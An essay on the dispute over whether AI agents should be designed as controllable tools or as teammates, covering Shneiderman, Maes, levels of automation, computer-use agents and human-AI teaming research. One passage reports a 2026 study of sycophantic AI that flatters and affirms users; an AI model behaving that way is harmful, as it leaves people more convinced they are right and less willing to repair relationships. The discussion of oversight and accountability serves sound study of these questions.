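# Tools or teammates: the dispute over human-like and autonomous AI since the arrival of agents

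## What the dispute is about, and what agents changed

Human-centered AI is a design movement whose best-known advocate is the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Its supporters want AI to increase human control, skill and responsibility. They think AI should be a powerful tool under its user's control, and that it is a mistake to present it as a partner or teammate. Many researchers in human-AI teaming, the field that studies people and AI systems working interdependently towards a common goal, think AI teammates are worth building. For a long time this was mainly an argument among designers and researchers. Since late 2024, companies have sold agents that operate computers and work for hours on their own, often under names such as coworker and teammate.

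### One task, two designs

Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent to reconcile a month of invoices. The agent must match each invoice to an order and a bank payment, find the ones that do not agree, and work out why.

A tool designer would put the whole month on one screen and make mismatched invoices stand out. The matching may be highly automated, but the accountant sets the tolerance (for example, ignoring differences under a dollar), can open any pair of documents with a click and can undo her changes. The program posts entries to the ledger only after she approves them, and it records her approval, so if the company pays a supplier twice, the record shows that she approved it.

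A designer who wants the system to be a teammate would give it a name and an account in the company's chat. An accountant writes that the books must close by Friday, and the system starts work in the ledger and the mailbox. It sends her a question about a doubtful invoice, emails a supplier about a missing one, and stores a note that this supplier always bills in two parts. The next month it starts without a request. The accountant has to attend to the work far less, which is the purpose of the design, but she also sees much less of it. If a supplier gets paid twice, she may have to read back through weeks of messages to find out how it happened.

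Both products could run on the same AI model and find the same mismatches, but they would probably get different instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand over long and complex work, participants gave human colleagues a general intent and left them to deal with the ambiguities. They gave AI rigid, exhaustive instructions because they expected it to go off course. On that evidence, however, the accountant might well treat even the teammate version as a tool. Participants wanted a system that would question a bad premise as an expert does, but they didn't want an imitation human or the social effort that a colleague requires.

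### What the words mean

In this dispute, a tool is a system whose actions a person starts, directs and answers for. A supertool is a highly automated tool. A teammate is a system that has a role alongside people, shares goals with them, communicates with them in both directions and takes some initiative.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal a person has set. A computer-use agent works through the screens, files and programs a person would use. A long-horizon agent works for hours or longer with little human input; researchers often measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. An agent can be either a tool or a teammate, because those words describe a system's place among people and "agent" describes what it does.

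Usage is much looser than this. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Operator* (2025), called "agent" a notoriously vague term, and "teammate" is no clearer. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) cites Hughes and Habli's review of 53 experiments on human-AI teaming, nearly half of which studied an assistant that acted only when its user started it. By the definitions above, many of those laboratory teammates were tools. *Out of sync* (2026) makes initiative and persistence the test, regardless of how well the system uses language, and classes much so-called human-AI collaboration as consultation, delegation or instruction. Anyone who cites experiments on "AI teammates" for or against today's agents should first check what the tested system could do.

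### Licklider, Engelbart and the 1997 debate

The idea of the computer as a partner goes back to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed handing such work to a machine so closely coupled to its user that the two could reason through a problem together, as colleagues do. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) aimed to increase a person's own ability to understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person using artifacts, language and methods, and he counted the computer among the artifacts. He gives the example of an architect who shapes a building on a screen and learns from the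 computer that one window will throw glare onto the road on midsummer mornings.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, treats these two works as the original split between teammate and tool, with Licklider's computer as a co-equal colleague. The split is less clear in the originals. Licklider's people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years", and his machine has "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Engelbart calls the architect's computer a "clerk", which is a human job. Both men left people in charge, though Licklider hoped for a joint process of thought and Engelbart for a more capable person.

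The argument took its modern form in two public debates, in January and March 1997, between Shneiderman and Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. In the excerpts published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the two have different users in mind. Shneiderman spoke for direct manipulation, interaction through visible objects and small, quick, reversible actions, such as dragging a file. He showed FilmFinder, a database that displayed films as dots by year and popularity and let users filter them with sliders. He also showed 4,700 juvenile justice cases on one screen. Odd lines in the pattern looked like a software bug but turned out to be drug cases from one county, all brought in on the same day. He argued that it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a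 tenth of a second. His deeper concern was that human-like agents deceive users and weaken the responsibility people take for their actions when they understand and control a system.

Maes replied that people had too much to do, and that overloaded people delegate. The Web had turned the computer from a closed space, where users had put every file in its place, into a network that changed constantly, and many of the new users had no training. Her software agents learned a user's preferences, kept running while the user did other things, and took initiative. With one of her systems, Kasbah, a student could have an agent sell a second-hand CD within two months, asking $12 and accepting no less than $9. Maes compared delegation to hiring a car mechanic. The owner gives up control over the details and never learns about engines, and Maes accepted both drawbacks.

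Maes and Shneiderman both made concessions. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and do not replace it, that users must be able to bypass an agent, and that the most successful agents so far were almost invisible. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, accepting that the underlying algorithms could adapt as long as the interface stayed predictable. He also praised Firefly, a recommendation service that came out of Maes's work. They still disagreed about responsibility. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents but saw no problem peculiar to agents, whereas Shneiderman thought that the language of "intelligent, autonomous agents" itself undermined human responsibility. It helped that Maes confined her work to applications where an error, such as suggesting the wrong Web page, did little harm.

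### The products that brought agents into use

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, opened a public beta of computer use, a feature that let developers direct Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. On OSWorld, a test of how well AI models use computers, the model completed 14.9 per cent of tasks from screenshots alone, against 7.8 per cent for the next-best system. When it could take more steps, it completed 22.0 per cent. It had trouble scrolling and dragging. Even so, companies such as Asana and DoorDash had begun to try it on tasks that took dozens, sometimes hundreds, of steps. Replit was using it to build a feature for Replit Agent,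 its product for building apps.

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, as a research preview for American subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. The user typed a task, and Operator carried it out in its own browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that the model behind Operator used the buttons, menus and text fields that people see, so it needed no special connection to each website. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) found the demonstrations unimpressive because they showed only tasks that people could already do easily without an agent.

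OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), contains both sides of the dispute. It presents the product as a change "from a passive tool to an active participant", but its safety section promises to keep users firmly in control. Users enter passwords and payment details themselves and have to supervise Operator closely on email and financial sites. Operator should ask for approval before it submits an order or sends an email, and OpenAI trained it to decline banking transactions. A system that waits for a task and stops for approval still comes close to the definition of a tool. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI integrated Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent, which subscribers could start by choosing "agent mode".

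By 2026 researchers were studying agents that stay with their users. *Out of sync* covers five weeks with Alex Ivy, an AI teammate built to take initiative and persist. Participants in *A Life of Its Own* (2026) had set up AI companions that wake on a schedule and use tools. One companion woke and searched its user's school website.

These systems upset the compromise Shneiderman offered in 1997, which left the visible interface to the user and put the agent underneath. A computer-use agent operates that interface itself, clicking the buttons that were meant for people under direct manipulation. Mistakes also do more harm than they did in Maes's examples. An agent with access to a mailbox and a ledger can email the wrong supplier or record the wrong payment, and nobody may notice until the end of the month.

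### Autonomy and human-likeness

Arguments about teammates often treat autonomy and human-likeness as one property. Autonomy is how many steps a system takes without a person, and whether it starts any of them unprompted. Human-likeness is a matter of how the system is presented, for example with a name, a voice, a personality or the word "I". Giving a system such features is called anthropomorphic design. Maes separated the two properties in 1997 when she pointed out that most agents had no human features. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) likewise treats human-likeness as a choice that designers should fit to the task, and notes that in many productivity tasks users do not prefer a human-like appearance.

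| | Plain | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no actions of its own | FilmFinder, with its dots and sliders | A companion chatbot that only converses |
| Carries out a series of actions | Operator; Replit Agent | Alex Ivy; a companion that wakes on a schedule and uses tools |

A chatbot can seem like a person without having any autonomy. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) observes that users have a strong tendency to credit AI companions with personalities of their own. The invoice agent, by contrast, could do the same reconciliation without a first name. Objecting to its name is therefore different from objecting to its access to the ledger, and removing the name would not make that access any safer.

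The grid is a simplification. Operator could take many steps but waited for a task, while Maes's agents made small suggestions without being asked. Such proactivity is only one part of autonomy. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should make the consequential decisions.

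Designers also do not fully control how human an agent seems. The companion users in *A Life of Its Own* understood the mechanisms they had configured and still experienced their agents as independent beings. One participant said that greater autonomy made the companion "more like an independent personality". These users had chosen to have a companion, so accountants may react differently to a program that matches invoices. But an agent with no name or face may still come to seem like somebody simply because it acts on its own for long periods.

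### The claims that evidence can test

A person can accept part of the case against teammates and reject the rest. The accountant may be glad of an agent that works all night and still not want to call it Alex. It makes sense, then, to test the claims separately, and with some care about old evidence. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) warns that it is often unclear which findings about earlier, more bounded systems carry over to agents whose course of action is open-ended. Five claims are at issue:

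- Control: whether a person can still direct a highly automated system, as Shneiderman's framework for human-centered AI holds, once the system chooses its own steps.
- Supervision: whether people check what an agent does when they have the chance. A request for approval protects only the user who reads it.
- Human-like design: whether a name, a personality or the word "I" leads users to trust a system more than they should, or helps them to work with it.
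- Responsibility: whether people become less willing to answer for a system's mistakes when it has the role of a colleague.
- Joint performance: whether a person and an agent together do better work than either would alone. Shneiderman closed his side of the 1997 debate with a plea for studies of this kind, with real users doing real tasks.

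## The case for AI as a controllable tool

Shneiderman's case for tools begins with the claim that a machine can take over more of the work and still leave its user in control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) presented this as a correction to how engineers had thought about automation for four decades.

### From one scale to two dimensions

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a list of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. An accountant who moved her invoice agent from level 5 to level 7 would read about entries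 after the agent had made them instead of approving them first.

On this scale, more automation means less control almost by definition, because most steps up take some decision away from the person. The scale had a long influence. The Society of Automotive Engineers adopted the same kind of scale for self-driving cars, with six levels from no automation to full autonomy. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken his levels more seriously than anyone expected. Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting" and admits that he repeated it in one of his own textbooks.

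His change was to measure automation and human control separately, on two axes, so that a design can score high on both. He gives the example of devices that deliver pain medicine to hospital patients:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and the device blocks doses that come too close together | The patient squeezes a trigger, and sensors and machine learning help to choose a safe dose |
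| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine varies the dose by time of day, activity and body readings |

Shneiderman prefers the design at the top right. It would also explain to patients why there is a limit, and staff in a hospital control center would monitor hundreds of the devices at once.

Shneiderman does not think every machine should combine high automation with high human control. An airbag must deploy too quickly for anyone to direct it, and a pianist does not want help with the playing. Computer control and human control can also each go too far. Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic flight-control system that depended on a single sensor, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. People with complete control can also make fatal mistakes, so Shneiderman's idea of high human control includes interlocks, which block an action under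 set conditions. For instance, pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. A program that blocked a second payment for the same invoice would also be an interlock.

### The phone camera

The phone camera is a good example of what he has in mind. The screen shows the picture the user would get at that moment, and updates as she moves or zooms. The camera sets the aperture and focus, and compensates for shaking hands and difficult light. She presses the button when she likes what she sees, and can crop or brighten the picture afterwards. The camera may mistakenly focus on a bush and leave the person behind it blurred, but a user who knows how can correct this by tapping the right spot.

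Shneiderman calls his design rules for such products the Prometheus Principles. They start from direct manipulation, which he defended against Maes in 1997, with AI now doing more of the work behind the interface. The interface should also give feedback on each action and be consistent enough for users to express what they want and revise it. It should show progress and confirm when the work is complete.

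A skeptic could say that the camera still fits on the old scale. It sets the exposure almost fully automatically and leaves the framing entirely to the photographer, so "high automation with high control" is just a good division of labor. That description seems fair, and it does little to weaken the framework as advice, which is to look for such divisions before giving up control. It is a bigger problem for the framework as a measure, because without an agreed way to add up the manual and automatic parts, nobody can say exactly where a new product belongs on the chart. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy among the work still to be done.

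Researchers still use the chart. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents it much as Shneiderman drew it and stresses that the right mix depends on where a task needs quick automatic action and where human learning matters most. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) labels the second axis "AI autonomy", which is a bigger change than it may appear. Shneiderman had often written "automation/autonomy", as if they were a single quantity, but an agent chooses what to do next, unlike a camera that adjusts its own focus. For autonomous systems, *Human-controllable AI* recommends that people set clear boundaries and oversee the system as it operates within them. This control is looser than that of a photographer, who sees each picture before taking it.

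### Four contrasts

In another paper of 2020, on what he calls AI's two grand goals, Shneiderman applied the same thinking to whole products. He summarised the argument on a web page, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2022). Some AI researchers want to emulate human behavior, and others want to build useful applications. He considers both goals valuable, but thinks designers go astray when they assume that a useful machine should be like a person. The paper offers them four choices, and in each he favors the second option. In slides from 2021, Shneiderman gave examples of the kinds of product he prefers:

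- Intelligent agent or powerful tool: spelling correction, camera controls and the Bloomberg Terminal, which puts large amounts of financial data in front of its users.
- Simulated teammate or teleoperated device: NASA's Mars rovers, and the da Vinci surgical system, whose instruments a surgeon guides from a console.
- Autonomous system or supervisory control, in which people watch over automated equipment and step in when necessary: the control center of a hospital.
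- Humanoid robot or appliance: a dishwasher, a rice cooker or a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

He calls the most powerful of these products supertools, and he has no objection to advanced AI inside them.

The contrasts are less sharp than they look. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover's operators have to send it instructions and wait to learn what it did, much as the accountant would with an agent that works overnight. A Roomba finds its own way around the furniture. But people don't think either machine has purposes of its own, and it is usually obvious who is running it. Shneiderman gives several arguments for keeping both of these true as machines become more capable.

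### Only people can answer for the result

The argument from responsibility holds that only people have intentions and can bear responsibility for what happens. Words such as "agent" and "teammate" suggest that a computer has intentions and can share responsibility. Shneiderman concludes that these words mislead users about who must answer for the result, and that designers should present a computer as something a person operates. In the 2020 framework paper, he flatly denies that computers are teammates, collaborators or partners.

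Shneiderman (2026) found some support in a study of sycophantic AI, which flatters users and affirms what they say. Myra Cheng and colleagues published the study in *Science* in March 2026, and he drew attention to it in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a post to his mailing list. People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. The study dealt with conflicts between people, so it is only indirect evidence about mistakes in work handed to an agent.

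The conclusion also does not follow from the two premises alone. A dog has no legal responsibility, but its owner can answer for it without controlling its every movement, and Maes thought people could answer for software agents in roughly the same way. Responsibility can also be clear but unfair, which is a harder problem. Suppose the accountant's agent takes two hundred steps overnight, and one of them is a wrong payment that she had no real chance to catch. If everyone calls the agent her tool, she gets the blame for the error.

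Shneiderman's wider program addresses this by not leaving everything to the user. He wants audit trails modelled on aircraft flight recorders, reviews of failures and near misses, and independent oversight from bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers. He also thinks people should see many fatal "human mistakes" as design failures. On that view, the accountant is responsible for what she could reasonably see and stop, and the company that built the agent is responsible for what it hid from her. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how much she can actually see and stop.

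### Users need to know what a system will do

People control a machine with the help of a mental model, an idea of how it will respond to their actions. They can form one when the machine behaves consistently and they can see the effects of what they do. When people are unsure what an autonomous system will do next, they must work harder to monitor it, and critics of autonomy whom Shneiderman cites found that performance often suffers. He therefore wants interfaces to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable.

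*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the tool and teammate metaphors, reports that critics often find tool supporters' examples too easy. They say the chosen products do not represent the complex, mentally demanding and parallel tasks for which others want teammates. Shneiderman's 2020 paper is open to this charge. It recommends high automation with high control for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions, but illustrates the combination with thermostats, elevators and dishwashers. The accountant wants an agent partly because she does not know how to track down a missing payment, and she might not need one if she could predict each step it would take.

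In Shneiderman's defence, a system can be predictable without every step being predictable. Few photographers know what aperture the camera will choose, but they know what the button does and have seen a preview of the picture. Similarly, an invoice program would show the accountant in advance which actions it can take without her, and the entries before they reach the ledger. This works for anything she can preview or undo. It works less well for an email to a supplier, which she cannot take back, or for a doubtful judgment in the middle of a long task, because checking it might mean repeating the work.

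### The products that succeeded

Shneiderman also argues from experience. Cameras, elevators and household appliances are widely accepted because they let people choose what they want and do it for them. Attempts at greater autonomy have produced some expensive failures. Google withdrew Flu Trends, which was supposed to predict flu outbreaks, after its early success did not last. High-frequency trading programs have lost billions of dollars within minutes. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) adds the case of a Tesla that drove into a white truck because it could not distinguish the truck from the sky. He concludes that designers who want reliable, successful products should build tools.

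This comparison sets good tools against bad autonomous systems, and nearly all the evidence is older than the agents now on sale. It is also uncertain which designs belong in which group. His 2021 slides class the pacemaker as an appliance, one of the designs he favors, but the 2020 paper puts it among machines with high automation and low human control. The pacemaker is a successful product even though its user does not operate it at all.

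In the 2020 paper, though, Shneiderman mostly uses his examples only to prove that high control and high automation can go together. One good camera is enough to prove that, but the examples don't show whether the same combination is possible when processing a month of invoices.

### Control, skill and confidence

Shneiderman thinks that people develop skill and self-efficacy, the belief that they can get something done, by acting for themselves and seeing the results. A design that keeps them in control should therefore make them more capable, whereas people who hand everything over may be unable to step in when the machine fails. His own framework also carries this risk. He acknowledged in 2020 that automation can erode the skills people need when it breaks down, and that it is difficult to stay alert with little to do.

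There is also evidence that constant control has drawbacks. *Human Tool* (2026) tested an agent that runs the work and calls on a person when it needs human judgment, roughly as a program calls a function. In a decision task and a creative task, calling on people selectively led to better performance and a lower mental workload than using them as continuous supervisors. The accountant might also do better if the agent brought her five doubtful invoices than if she watched it match five hundred.

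But people can get better results without becoming better at the work. Some participants in *Human Tool* felt "carried along" by the agent's strong guidance, and the paper suggests adding checkpoints to make human control and authorship more explicit. It also warns that the results may not apply to longer or higher-stakes work. A more useful test of Shneiderman's claim about skill would be to take the agent away after a few months and see how well people managed.

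Guest (2025) raises a different doubt in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, about whether a chatbot resembles an ordinary tool. A person sawing wood contributes a good deal of labor and skill, while a chatbot user contributes a prompt and, in Guest's view, loses the chance to learn anything substantial. Guest's discussion of calculators suggests that the user's existing skills also matter. A child who cannot yet add can use a calculator to avoid learning how, while an adult who already knows arithmetic keeps her skills and saves time. Similarly, an agent that reconciles invoices could save an experienced accountant an evening but deprive a trainee of the practice she needs. Control over the agent would not by itself give the trainee that practice. She would also need a reason to do some of the matching herself.

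### The 2026 keynote

On March 23, 2026, Shneiderman updated this case in a keynote at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for and use information. He called generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed", according to *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction* (2026) by the conference's general chairs, Chirag Shah of the University of Washington and Ryen White of Microsoft. The keynote discussed papers by both chairs. In the abstract CHIIR published, his examples of better design include Amazon's shopping menus and Google Scholar's time filters.

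White argued in 2024 that natural language is a powerful way for people to tell a search system what they want, and that agents would spare them from breaking a large task into smaller ones. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, a written account of the keynote dated April 30, Shneiderman (2026) objects to the blank box where people type their requests because it gives them little idea of what they could ask for. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about.

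Shneiderman's alternative adds a control panel to the text box. A user might request a coming-of-age story about a teenage boy in Seattle in 1960. Below her request, lists of goals, styles, tones and formats would let her choose fiction, then a humorous style, then perhaps a sarcastic tone. Further panels, adapted to her needs, would help her refine the request, and AI could set the defaults and make recommendations. The design relies on people finding it easier to recognise an option than to recall one. It also removes the suggestion that somebody human-like is behind the screen, which Shneiderman thinks makes the user's responsibility clearer.

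Shneiderman believes that such an interface would lead more people to take on ambitious tasks, but he reports no test of it. Shah suggested to him that the most useful next step might be a competition to design a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt. Shneiderman's precedents are sites for booking flights, hotels and restaurants, where designers know most of what a customer will want to specify, but they cannot list in advance everything a person might want from a language model. Users can still type requests that the panel doesn't cover, though it may help less as requests become more unusual.

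### Why "just a tool" may not be enough

Shah shares much of Shneiderman's dislike of the language of partnership. In a passage that Shneiderman quotes from *Why "human-AI collaboration" obscures what actually happens in information seeking* (2025), Shah and Lynda Tamine argue that the metaphor of collaboration misrepresents what happens between people and AI and hides important questions about agency, accountability and labor.

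In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) argues that people who credit an AI system as a collaborator overlook the human workers whose labor made it possible, many of them in the Global South. Sarkar considers "tool" or "instrument" both more accurate and fairer.

In *Oil and Water*, Shah (2025) argues that people and AI cannot be partners in seeking information, for three reasons. AI processes patterns without experiencing anything, while people try to resolve real uncertainty and build an understanding. It produces its output almost instantly and in separate exchanges, rather than learning over time through repeated encounters with sources, as people do. It also has no needs of its own and, unlike people, nothing at stake in the answer. Shah wants designers to treat AI as sophisticated infrastructure and judge it by how well it supports human agency.

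The argument about time no longer fits current agents very well. Some now run "for hours or days on end", according to *AgentGUI* (2026), and Alex Ivy worked alongside people for five weeks. The argument about stakes holds up better, because an agent that pays the wrong supplier does not have to explain itself to an angry manager or worry about its job.

Before the conference, Shneiderman wrote to Shah that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah replied that this was correct about what the machine is but might understate the practical stakes. Unlike a hammer, he wrote, AI systems change what their users believe they know, reduce their motivation to learn, and shift the credit for knowledge in ways that make it harder to hold anyone accountable. He wrote that they have these effects because people deploy them as if they had agency. He thought "supertool" captured the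 point well and wished he had used the word himself.

Shah's objection partly supports Shneiderman, because Shah blames the harm on how people present and deploy these systems. But it also shows that calling a system a tool is not much of a safeguard. The accountant could think of her agent as a tool, accept its explanation of a missing payment without checking, and come away believing she understands her own books. To find out whether a supertool avoids this, someone would have to measure what its users know and how much they still want to learn. Shah and Shneiderman may also understand the word "supertool" differently. For Shneiderman, a supertool amplifies its user's abilities, while Shah seems to like the word because it also allows for a tool that changes its user.

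### Tasks that last for hours

After the conference, White wrote to Shneiderman that a key question was how to keep people "empowered, in control, learning". He found this especially interesting now that AI was beginning to tackle long, complex tasks and there were new ways to coordinate agents. Shneiderman quotes the message just before his conclusion but does not address it there. He does not appear to have explained since how a supertool would carry out a task lasting hours. His proposed control panel helps people say what they want before the work begins and revise the request once they see a result, but it gives them no way to direct the work in between.

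His earlier writing contains parts of an answer. A dishwasher's owner chooses a setting, leaves the machine to run for a long time on sensors and timers, and can stop it to add another plate. His design rules call for progress indicators and completion reports. For large numbers of machines he imagined control centers, including regional ones that would manage the traffic flow of thousands of cars. An invoice program designed like this might show how many invoices it had matched, let the accountant pause it at any point, and finish with a list of doubtful cases. But an agent, unlike a dishwasher running the cycle its owner selected, decides what to do as it goes along, so the accountant may be able to infer little about what it is doing at noon from the settings she chose at nine o'clock.

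Other researchers have begun to build controls for this situation. *AgentGUI* describes an open-source interface for watching and steering several long-running agents at once. In its developers' demonstrations, users understood complicated records of an agent's work 38 per cent faster, and one locally hosted agent completed up to 34 percentage points more of its proof-of-concept tasks. Shneiderman would probably recognise the visual display and the means to intervene. The developers also acknowledge that studying what an agent did takes up some of the time a person hoped to save by delegating. A better display can reduce this problem but not remove it.

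## The case for AI as a teammate

Researchers who favor AI teammates want the agent to share the work of briefing it, watching it and clearing up its misunderstandings. Their argument draws heavily on how people work together, so it starts with a definition of a team.

### What the definition requires

The fullest recent definition comes from Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of the field. They define human-AI teaming as a process between one or more people and one or more AI systems with at least some autonomy, who act as team members and pursue a common goal. The definition also covers how the members work:

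- Interdependence: each member's results depend on what the others do.
- Complementary abilities: each member brings something the others lack. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, give the usual division, in which people supply judgment, creativity and social intelligence while AI processes data and finds patterns without tiring.
- Changing roles: members adjust who does what as the work goes on.
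- Shared awareness: members tell each other what they intend, keep track of the same situation and have compatible mental models of the task.
- Mutual communication: questions, information and requests go in both directions, and the members trust each other.

This list is demanding but hard to apply. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, ask how a researcher could use it to tell a teammate from a "mere AI tool", and what it means to share a goal with an AI. The accountant wants the books to close by Friday and her agent has instructions to close them by then, but the definition doesn't specify whether that counts as a shared goal.

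Researchers most often use interdependence to distinguish a team from a person using a program. Hughes and Habli take four kinds of it from psychological research on human teams. In pooled interdependence, members work separately and combine their results, as when the agent takes half the suppliers and the accountant takes the rest. In sequential interdependence, one member must finish before another can start, as when the agent matches the invoices and the accountant then reviews them. In reciprocal interdependence, two members go back and forth. For example, the accountant explains an odd discount, the agent rechecks earlier invoices from that supplier, and the recheck raises a new question. In intensive interdependence, everyone works together at once, as when the accountant, a purchasing manager and the agent each have some of the facts needed to settle a disputed bill.

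This vocabulary helps describe how work fits together, but it does not prove that a machine is a teammate. As Hughes and Habli point out, a generous reader could find interdependence even in a calculator or an automatic light.

### The same invoices, with a teammate

Suppose a company has to close its books in three days. A good tool would match the invoices, show the accountant the exceptions and wait. A teammate would have to do several more things.

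Before starting, the AI would tell her its plan, which might be to begin with the foreign suppliers, whose payments take longest to clear, and leave the disputed bills until Thursday. She could object before it did the work in the wrong order. If she mentioned that two suppliers had merged, it would tell her how it understood this, perhaps as a reason to treat their invoices as one account from the first of the month. She might reply that the merger took effect a month later.

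By noon the agent might have forty questions. A tool could list them all, but a teammate would notice that the accountant had spent the morning with the auditors and had not answered its last six messages. For now, it would ask only about the two invoices blocking the rest. When it found a payment that nothing in the ledger explained, it would describe what it had already tried and ask for help, going to the purchasing manager if he was more likely to know. If the accountant decided to deal with the largest supplier herself, it would leave that account alone and take over some of her routine reminders.

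Some of this is possible without a teammate. A progress screen can show what a program will do next, and a form can sort questions by urgency. But the agent in this example also has to track what the accountant knows, how busy she is and what she would want to hear about, which requires following her calendar and messages. An employee might reasonably refuse to have software watch her this closely, even if it did so only to interrupt her less.

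### Who does the coordinating

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues set out what automation would need to work with people as a teammate. They observed that people who do something together seldom state their agreement to continue, and instead rely on subtle signals that they are still taking part. They may also acknowledge a message, show how they have interpreted it, and indicate that they are preparing for the next step.

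The ten challenges turn these habits into requirements for machines. An agent should be predictable and open to redirection. It should make its status and intentions obvious and be able to interpret those of its partners. It should also negotiate about goals, help manage everyone's attention, and help keep down the effort of coordination. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had earlier singled out two of these qualities as fundamental: observability and directability. Observability means people can see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and directability means they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need.

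The argument for AI teammates is that when a machine lacks these abilities, people have to do all the coordinating. The accountant must work out what a silent agent is doing, keep track of what it hasn't been told, pass information between it and her colleagues, and decide when to stop it. This work may grow as the agent takes on more tasks. The US National Academies addressed the problem in a 2022 report on human-AI teaming, written for the Air Force. The committee expected AI to remain brittle enough to need people, who would have to understand and predict its actions to intervene usefully.

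Much of this is close to what Shneiderman wants, since he also asks for systems that people can predict, inspect and correct. Klein and colleagues also based their analysis partly on principles they called "human-centered computing". But while Shneiderman wants the user to understand the system, Klein and colleagues also want the system to interpret the user and help decide what the goal should be.

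In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues proposed coactive design, an approach that puts interdependence at the center. They wanted robots to behave less like remote-controlled tools, but also less like independent automatons, so their argument is not a general one for autonomy. By that standard, an agent that works alone all night and delivers a finished ledger in the morning is a rather poor teammate, however capable it is. It would be a better one if it had asked the accountant its questions before the accountant went home.

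### What a command leaves unused

Another argument for teammates is that an agent may detect things the accountant would never think to ask about. For example, an agent that has read every invoice, contract and email may detect that a supplier's prices have crept up each month. If it only answers commands, she may not find out.

*From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (Yan, 2025) describes four levels of agency that AI can have when students work together, from an instrument that obeys commands to a peer collaborator. At the lowest level, the system can draw a graph on request, but it cannot challenge a mistaken assumption, help settle a disagreement or prompt the students to reflect.

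Yan cites some evidence that AI helps more when it takes the initiative. In a randomised trial that Yan ran with other researchers, 117 students worked with complicated charts of learning data. Those whose AI agent asked them guiding questions understood the charts better than those whose agent waited for questions, and better than those who got guidance without an agent. The benefit lasted after the intervention ended. In a study of 18 programmers, an assistant that offered suggestions unprompted made them more efficient than one that only responded to prompts. However, badly timed suggestions disrupted their work. The disruption eased when the assistant showed its presence on the screen and had more context. Poor timing could therefore cancel out the benefit of initiative, which is one reason Klein and colleagues treated attention as something teammates must manage together.

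A visual display is another alternative to a teammate, besides a command box. In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman's display of juvenile justice cases let people spot an odd pattern nobody had asked about. A chart of supplier prices could do the same for the accountant, and she could look at it when she had time. The teammate's advantage is probably greatest when the useful facts are scattered across contracts and emails and won't fit on a chart.

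### A function or a person

The most serious human-centered objection is still that only people can be accountable for the result. If an agent counts as a teammate, an accountant may assume that somebody has taken responsibility for a payment when nobody has.

Researchers who defend the word "teammate" reply that it describes what the system does and does not imply that the system is a person. In the clearest version of this reply, Yan accepts that AI lacks consciousness and cannot share intentions with people the way people do with each other, so it cannot be an "authentic" collaborator. Yan argues that it can still be a "functional" one if it does what a good collaborator does. It can take turns, adopt a role such as critic, offer a different view and contribute to the shared task without needing to understand the goal as a human would.

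That is a good answer to the objection that a machine cannot be a teammate because it has no mind, but a weaker one to the objection about responsibility. Yan's own summary of what makes human collaboration work includes individual accountability, and a system does not become accountable by taking turns. People must therefore decide in advance which of them answers for which of the agent's actions. The accountant might answer for the entries she approves, and her manager for the decision to let the agent email suppliers.

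A record of the agent's actions would help, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* that it creates accountability only if it reaches someone with the authority to question, correct or justify a decision.

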